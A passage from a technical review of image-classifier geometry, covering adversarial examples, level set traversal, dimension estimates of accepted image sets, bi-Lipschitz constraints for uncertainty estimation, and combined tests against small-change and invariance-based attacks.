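where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. They had chosen the radii to give roughly the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's set. With R = 1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would have a squared distance of about 468, close to the 512 between two random points. High dimension therefore brings a set close to everything only if the set is also wide.

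### Dimension and robustness across networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have sets of lower dimension, and that these sets lie further from any image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. Dimension fell as robustness rose, on both measures. The average squared distance from a noise image to the set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Tests on nine ImageNet classes showed the same trends.

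Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150, compared with 10 and 24 for photographs. Their samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance. The samples also had too much fine detail relative to coarse structure. Most looked like noise, and the few recognisable ones came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, these classes were horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

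Robustness can increase a lot before the dimension falls much. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the participation ratio was still 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. The frog figure is barely lower than that of a network with no robustness.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend for other kinds of robustness in an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, on which Ganguli also worked. They chose a class and cut image space with random flat slices, each passing through a training image of another class. They then searched each slice for an image to which the network gave a 50% probability of the chosen class. A slice of few dimensions will usually meet the set of such images only if the set has many dimensions, so they could infer the set's dimension from the lowest-dimensional slices that reliably contained one.

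All ten CIFAR-10 classes had more than 3,000 dimensions by this method. But networks with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and to 15 standard kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets also raised the dimension, while averaging the outputs of several networks lowered it and improved accuracy. Fort and colleagues did not compare networks under deliberate attack, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a lower dimension is not a general sign of a more robust network, and the 2026 paper doesn't discuss the difference between the two sets of findings.

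### Walking from one photograph towards another

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, explored what networks accept by starting from photographs instead of noise. Their Level Set Traversal algorithm starts at a source image, say a goose, and moves towards a target, say a terrier, while keeping the network confident that it sees a goose. A level set is the set of all images with the same confidence, like a contour line on a map. Each step works as follows:

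1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and the current image, and the gradient g of the loss for "goose".
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − g(g·Δ)/‖g‖². A small move in this direction hardly changes the loss, and so hardly changes the confidence. Move 1% of the way along it.
3. Take a tiny step against g, changing each pixel value by at most 0.002, to restore any confidence lost because the level set is curved.

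The walk ends after 400 steps, or earlier if confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value. Each step rules out movement along only one of 150,528 directions, so the walk can continue almost straight towards the target. If nothing blocked it, 400 steps that each covered 1% of the remaining distance would leave about 2% of the original distance.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images typically differed from their targets by 0.008 per pixel value, or about two steps out of 255. The network still labelled the near-copy of the terrier "goose". Such an image is an adversarial example when compared with the terrier and a colliding image when compared with the goose.

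The new finding is that the network remained confident on the images in between, with an average confidence in "goose" of 0.96 along the straight line from the goose to the final image. An ordinary targeted attack can also make the network classify a terrier as a goose, but confidence fell to nearly zero on the line from a goose photograph to that image. The walk worked for arbitrary pairs of photographs, so Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the accepted region as star-like, with an arm extending towards almost any other photograph.

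They also measured confidence across triangles whose corners were the source and two final images:

| Network | Difference from target | Confidence in source image | Average along lines | Average across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
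| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-50 results that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse. The results for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, are less clear because its average confidence across the triangles fell. In both robust networks, the walk also stopped further from the target, and some final images kept visible traces of the source. Nobody asked people to label the mixtures inside the triangles, and many near the source corner probably still look like a goose.

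The robust ResNet-50 accepted more mixtures of photographs than the ordinary one, while the accepted sets of Salvatore and colleagues' robust networks were further from noise. These results are compatible because a set can expand around photographs while its boundary moves away from noise.

### What the dimension figures measure

Strictly speaking, any non-empty set of images that a network accepts with confidence above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions. The network's confidence changes continuously, so if it exceeds 0.9 for one image, it also exceeds 0.9 for all images close enough to it, in every direction. The set of images that people accept as cats has all 3,072 dimensions too, because people still see a cat when faint noise of any pattern covers the photograph. The 10 or 20 dimensions of photographs describe the pictures that people take, which are a tiny share of the pictures they would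 accept as cats. The comparison is therefore between the images a network accepts and the photographs people take.

The estimates measure the spread of the samples, which depends on where the search begins. For N samples of pure noise, without any search, the expected participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values reported for ordinary networks. The search evidently moved the images so little that they kept the spread of the noise. If it had started from plain single-colour images and moved them equally little, the ratio would have been about three.

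The samples show that a tiny change to almost any noise image makes an ordinary network confident that the image is of a cat. This result is about the distance between noise images and images the network classifies as cats, and the high participation ratio adds little independent evidence.

This also weakens the link that Salvatore and colleagues found between dimension and distance. Samples keep the starting noise's high participation ratio if the search ends nearby, but tend to lose it if the search travels far. Both measurements come from the same searches, so they would probably be correlated whatever the shape of the set. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also excludes many real photographs from robust networks' sets. On test images they classify correctly, these networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60 to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

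The distances are also much larger than real attacks. For the lowest-dimensional sets, the squared distance from noise is about 600, and Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from photographs were only slightly shorter. An attack within 8/255 has a squared size of at most 3, yet such attacks still fool the most robust networks on many images. Some of the gap may arise because the search doesn't find the nearest member of the set. An attack also only has to change the label, not reach 90% confidence in the wrong class.

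### Does a smaller set make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that their case is stronger because nobody had trained the 18 networks to reduce dimension. But this also means the comparison cannot show that reducing dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training directly moves wrong answers away from the training photographs, and the lower dimension may be a side effect. A better experiment would train an ordinary network to give low-confidence answers on noise, without training it on attacked photographs, and then test whether attacks on photographs became harder.

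They also claim that networks cannot become robust unless the sets of images they accept as each class become about as low-dimensional as those of people. This is not strictly necessary for robustness within a fixed bound. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label to every image within 8/255 of a photograph and confidently labels everything else "cat". If photographs of different classes always differ by more than 16/255 at some pixel, no attack within the bound can succeed. The classifier still accepts nearly all noise images as cats, and the estimated dimension of its "cat" set would be close to 3,072. It meets the usual definition of robustness, although it would fail just outside the bound and ordinary training might never produce it.

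Adversarial examples can also arise when a network accepts hardly any wrong images. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. But a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

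Gilmer and colleagues proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, even a small error rate puts most points close to an error. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north. Errors are farthest from other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere begins 2.3 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator, so even then a typical point is about 0.10 from an error. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises this distance to only about 0.23.

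A perfect classifier exists for this task, and a network with a suitable design learned it from unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, a network of the same design got most of the 500 axes of its boundary wrong, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

Photographs may not behave like points on a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robust classifiers for real images. Such classifiers may exist but be hard to find with current algorithms.

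Other theorems about high-dimensional spaces assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over image space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on three image collections at several resolutions. They drew a box around each class and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. For classes this concentrated, one of the main theorems gives only a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative.

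Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of pictures of vegetable seeds required a mean squared change per pixel value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 by 64 pixels and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 by 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### A possible common cause

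Both failures could follow from the small number of dimensions that real pictures fill, in which case neither would cause the other. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises codimension, which is the number of pixel values minus the number of dimensions the data fill. If photographs of a class fill about 20 of 3,072 dimensions, the training images leave the network's labels almost unconstrained in some 3,050 directions. The network can then label every photograph correctly and still mislabel images that differ very slightly from one. For the same reason, it could also confidently assign classes to noise and other images that never occur in training.

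Codimension cannot explain everything, because it is the same for all 18 CIFAR-10 networks although their robustness differs greatly. The way training uses the free directions must matter too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the learning method also matters, since in their setting a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, can be robust with far fewer examples than adversarial training needs. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors on the spheres where the data lie, so adversarial examples do not depend on directions that lead away from the data.

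Measurements of the decision boundary near photographs fit both the common-cause account and that of Salvatore and colleagues. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest point at which a network's label changed. They then searched for the nearest such point at right angles to the first direction, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter.

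Misclassified images therefore lie close to a photograph in many directions, which counts against the early idea that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets. But 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072, and the distance to a boundary does not show how far the region beyond it extends. Paiton and colleagues confirm that other classes are close to photographs, but they do not show that this is because the network accepts too many images.

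## Can a network be built to avoid both failures?

A network's features would escape both failures if a small change to an image moved them only a little and a large change always moved them noticeably. The bi-Lipschitz condition expresses this as a pair of limits:

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′

Here f(x) is the list of features, and L₁ and L₂ are fixed positive numbers. Suppose L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2. An attack within 8/255 changes a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7 in l2 distance, so the upper limit keeps the features within 3.4 of their original values. Two images that are 20 apart have features at least 10 apart, so the lower limit prevents a collision.

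The condition guarantees less about labels. A shift of 3.4 can still change the label if the decision boundary is closer than that. Features that are 10 apart can still lie on the same side of the boundary, as with the 3 that a classifier still labels "3" after its loops are closed. The lower limit therefore rules out feature collisions but not invariance-based adversarial examples.

### Stretching in one direction, shrinking in another

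The Jacobian of a network at an image is the table of each feature's derivative with respect to each pixel value. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks tiny changes in different directions. The lower and upper limits together require every singular value to be at least L₁ and at most L₂.

A map that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.01 has singular values 10 and 0.01. A change of 0.1 in the first coordinate moves the output by 1, and so does a change of 100 in the second. The map is too sensitive in one direction and nearly insensitive in the other. It is still bi-Lipschitz, with L₁ = 0.01 and L₂ = 10, so the condition is useful only if the two constants are fairly close. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, call the ratio L₂/L₁ the distortion, which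 is 1,000 here.

Controlling the singular values at every image guarantees the upper limit but not the lower one. For example, the map from (u, v) to (eᵘ cos v, eᵘ sin v), with u between 0 and 1, stretches every tiny change by a factor between 1 and 2.72. But it wraps this strip around a ring, so two points with the same u land in the same place if their v values differ by 2π.

### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

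Most research on the lower limit comes from uncertainty estimation, where a network should detect images unlike its training data and pass them to a person. One approach replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the similarity between two feature lists is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them. It falls from 0.61 at a distance of 1 to 0.01 at 3.

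This approach fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image the features of a familiar one, a problem researchers call feature collapse. A network trained on cats and dogs might give a photo of a mouse the features of a cat and then confidently answer "cat".

Training can cause this directly. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues studied networks trained together with a Gaussian process in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). The training objective includes a penalty that shrinks as the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples shrinks. For two examples with similarity s, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − s², which falls from 1 to 0.19 as s rises from 0 to 0.9. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by moving features closer together. In a task with two clusters of points, an unconstrained network squeezed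 the whole plane onto a line and placed an unrelated point among the features of one class.

### Ways to impose the limits

A two-sided gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the size of the derivatives moves away from a target. It is a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that its effect depends heavily on the term's weight. It can also miss a blind direction, in which changing the input doesn't change the output. For example, a map that keeps one coordinate and deletes the other has derivatives of overall size 1, so it incurs no penalty when the target is 1.

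The most common remedy combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual block computes x + g(x), which adds a learned change to its own input. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, and the block's output distances are between 1 − α and 1 + α times its input distances. Spectral normalisation limits g by rescaling each weight matrix W whenever its largest singular value σ exceeds a chosen cap c:

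W ← c · W / σ

Each block multiplies the limits, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. These are the limits for ten blocks:

| α | L₁ | L₂ | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | 6 trillion |

A small α keeps the distortion low, but it also keeps each block close to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn. In practice researchers usually set the cap between 3 and 6. This removes the lower limit, because even a cap of 1 allows g(x) = −x, which makes the block output zero for every image. Batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step between layers, can also break the upper limit, because it can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore normalised those layers as well, which Liu, Padhy and colleagues had not done in their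 earlier method.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi avoid building up the limits layer by layer. Their network computes

f(x) = y\*(x) + αx, where y\*(x) is the y that maximises ⟨x, y⟩ − F(y)

F is a learned function that curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature 1/β, so y\* moves by at most β times the change in x, and never against it. Adding αx then guarantees L₁ = α and L₂ = α + β for the whole network. When trained to imitate a sudden jump with a maximum slope of 50, this network reached 99.9% of the allowed slope, while one with spectral normalisation reached 32.5%. However, a single network of this kind cannot represent y = −x, and every prediction requires solving an optimisation problem.

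Recent work uses all these approaches. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses residual connections and spectral normalisation. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) plans motion with BiLipNet, another network with certified limits, and treats the distortion as an adjustable setting. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a bi-Lipschitz term to the loss and replaces ReLU with functions such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It also lists softplus and ELU as suitable, but their slopes approach zero for very negative inputs, so the slopes have no lower limit above zero across all inputs.

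### Better detection, but for unclear reasons

The usual test is to train a network on one collection of images and check whether it is less certain about images from another. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with photographs of house numbers. One method scored 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and another scored 0.876 and 0.958. But the unconstrained networks were VGG-19s, which have no residual connections, and the constrained ones were wide residual networks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture.

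Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, used the same wide residual design for every method:

| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| Gradient penalty (DUQ) | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| Spectral normalisation, Gaussian process (SNGP) | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| Spectral normalisation, density of features (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 |
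| Five ordinary networks combined | 0.977 | 0.921 |

The ordinary network already scored 0.944 on house numbers, so the constraint probably explains only part of the large gains in the earlier comparison. DDU, the paper's own method, also measures uncertainty differently, by how common an image's features are in the training data, so its advantage doesn't come from spectral normalisation alone.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with their own network in a test on pictures of clothing. The score rose from 0.862 to 0.896 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, and from 0.900 to 0.964 when they were letters in various fonts. But they set α to 0 in this test, so the network had no guaranteed lower limit, and the gain cannot be evidence that one works.

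Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether stronger regularisation gives better uncertainty estimates. It did not reliably do so for the bi-Lipschitz methods, and they suspect this is because those methods rely on pixel distance. Estimates improved clearly with regularisation only for a method that requires a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features. They also measured how well uncertainty separates right from wrong answers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. DDU scored 0.673, below the ordinary network's 0.782, while SNGP scored 0.833 and a combination of several networks 0.850. Postels and colleagues attribute DDU's low score to the fact that it estimates uncertainty from the features alone, without using the network's predicted probabilities.

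A network needs a good output layer as well as a well-behaved feature layer. When van Amersfoort and colleagues increased the training data for a simple curve from 1,000 to a million points, SNGP became almost certain even in regions with no data, because of how it approximates the Gaussian process. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) found the same problem in a repeat of this test.

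*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) avoids retraining by using an earlier layer whose features have not collapsed. It finds this layer by dividing the variance of the features within classes by their total variance, and treats a value below 0.2 as collapse. With VGG-16, the method raised the score for telling clothing from digits from 0.93 to 1.0. With ResNet-18, it scored 0.99, the same as the ordinary network and the network with spectral normalisation. The variance ratio is an average over familiar images, so it does not rule out collisions between particular pairs.

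### Why the lower limit cannot hold for every image

The guarantee for residual blocks assumes that the output has as many numbers as the input. ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, so some pairs of images must collide. For such a pair, the distance between the features is zero but the distance between the images is not, so L₁ cannot be positive. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that earlier work on uncertainty had overlooked this. Liu, Padhy and colleagues later accepted that strict preservation of distances is "both impossible and likely undesirable".

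We can use the Jacobian to find such pairs. With 2,048 features, at least 148,480 of the 150,528 directions have a singular value of zero. A step of size ε in one of these directions changes the features by only about ε², times a constant that depends on the network. The next step can then follow a zero direction at the new image. A thousand steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 10 and change the features by about 0.1 times the constant. Ten thousand steps of 0.001 cover the same distance and change them by about 0.01 times the constant, so we can make the feature change as small as we like by taking smaller steps.

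Smith and colleagues used a version of this walk that needs less computation and closely resembles Level Set Traversal. They found images that are far apart but have nearly the same features. They found little sign of collapse in ordinary data sets.

They also proved a weaker guarantee for pairs of images whose difference is dominated by coarse patterns. When a network shrinks an image by keeping every second pixel, alternating black and white pixel columns become solid black or solid white, but coarse differences survive. For these pairs, if the learned part g of a residual block reduces every distance by at least a fixed percentage, the block preserves a minimum share of the coarse difference.

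For a whole network, coarse patterns must also dominate the differences between features at each layer before the image shrinks. On pictures of clothing, this condition held for 86% of the inputs but only 18 to 51% of the later features in networks with a cap below 1. The conclusion still held in every case tested. But the conclusion also held 86 to 100% of the time in networks without spectral normalisation, so this check barely distinguishes the remedy from ordinary training.

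The guarantee also covers only differences coarse enough to appear on a 7-by-7 grid, the size to which ResNet-50 reduces a photograph before averaging the grid into 2,048 features. Most of what separates one breed of dog from another is too fine to appear on such a grid. Smith and colleagues could still find collisions that involved coarse changes. They prevented these by filtering out fine patterns after every block, but this greatly reduced accuracy.

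A lower limit could still hold among photographs alone, because they fill only a small part of image space. But such a limit would not protect against constructed images such as metamers, which lie outside that part.

### Preserving the wrong distances

Even a perfect lower limit would preserve differences that a classifier should ignore. A 7 moved two pixels to the left is far from the original in pixel distance, so its features would have to change too. The same applies to noise and changes in brightness.

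Tramèr and colleagues showed that a harmless change and a change of class can have the same pixel size, as with the tennis ball and the strawberry. A good classifier should shrink the harmless change and magnify the change of class. If it shrinks the first by a factor of 10 and magnifies the second by a factor of 10, its distortion is at least 100. A network with a distortion near 1 can't do either, because its features reproduce pixel distance almost exactly. Bringing L₁ and L₂ closer together therefore strengthens the guarantee but makes the classifier less useful.

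Liu, Padhy and colleagues define their condition with a "suitable" distance that reflects meaningful differences. With such a distance, the two limits would match the two failures much better. But spectral normalisation controls straight-line distance, and an exact measure of what people see would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

### Giving lost differences back to the network

In *Task-Relevant Null-Space Residuals for Non-Injective Neural Mappings*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave a layer's collisions in place and add a side branch that carries the differences the layer removes. Training then determines which of these differences the network uses.

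They tested this on vision transformers that save computation by merging similar patches into a weighted average. Suppose two patches have the feature values 2 and 6. Their average is 4, the same as for 3 and 5, so later layers cannot tell the two pairs apart. The null-space residuals are what remains after subtracting the average: −2 and +2 for the first pair, −1 and +1 for the second. In general, if a layer computes Y = AX, the method splits its input into

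X = UY + Z, with AZ = 0

where U maps the output back to the size of the input and Z is the part that the layer removes. Averaging the residuals again would give zero, so the side branch first processes each one separately and gives them different weights.

The task was to label every pixel of a photograph, and the score measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. The method improved the score in 34 of 36 settings. The largest gain was in a network that merged patches heavily, where the score rose from 18.31 to 49.82 points. Without merging, the score was 64.85. Gains were small under light merging. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern is consistent across three merging methods and three sets of photographs.

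This is good evidence that discarded differences can be useful, and the method doesn't require preserving every pixel difference. But it doesn't give a lower limit for the whole network, because other layers can still cause collisions. It also doesn't limit how strongly the side branch responds to small changes, and the main experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

### Tests against both kinds of attack

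The main studies of distance-aware networks measure how well the networks detect unfamiliar images. This tests neither failure, because an adversarial example is close to a familiar image, and an invariance-based one may look like an ordinary member of another class. None of the bi-Lipschitz methods above comes with a test that combines deliberate attacks with images relabelled by people.

Invertible networks have a similar gap. Jacobsen and colleagues called them promising because they cannot become insensitive to any change before the final layer, but the researchers' experiments had already found collisions at that layer. The independence cross-entropy was meant to prevent these collisions, but Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that its inventors did not report results against small-change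 attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues tested existing defences against both kinds of attack. Rauter and colleagues trained a network on both, using MNIST and the network design of Mądry and colleagues. Ten people labelled 500 digits that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm had altered. The team measured the network's accuracy under PGD attacks of up to 0.3 and its agreement with people on 100 digits altered by hand.

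| Training | Ordinary digits | Under PGD attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both gave the best balance, but it did not match the best score on either test. With labels assigned by the algorithm instead of by people, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9% after the extra training.

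These results show that a network can gain much of the protection against small changes while losing less of its agreement with people. The evidence is limited because each of the two attack tests used only 100 images, so most scores have a margin of error of about 8 to 10 percentage points. The altered digits were also fixed in advance, while PGD searched for each network's weaknesses. Searching for class changes that a particular network misses could find more errors, but people would have to label the results.
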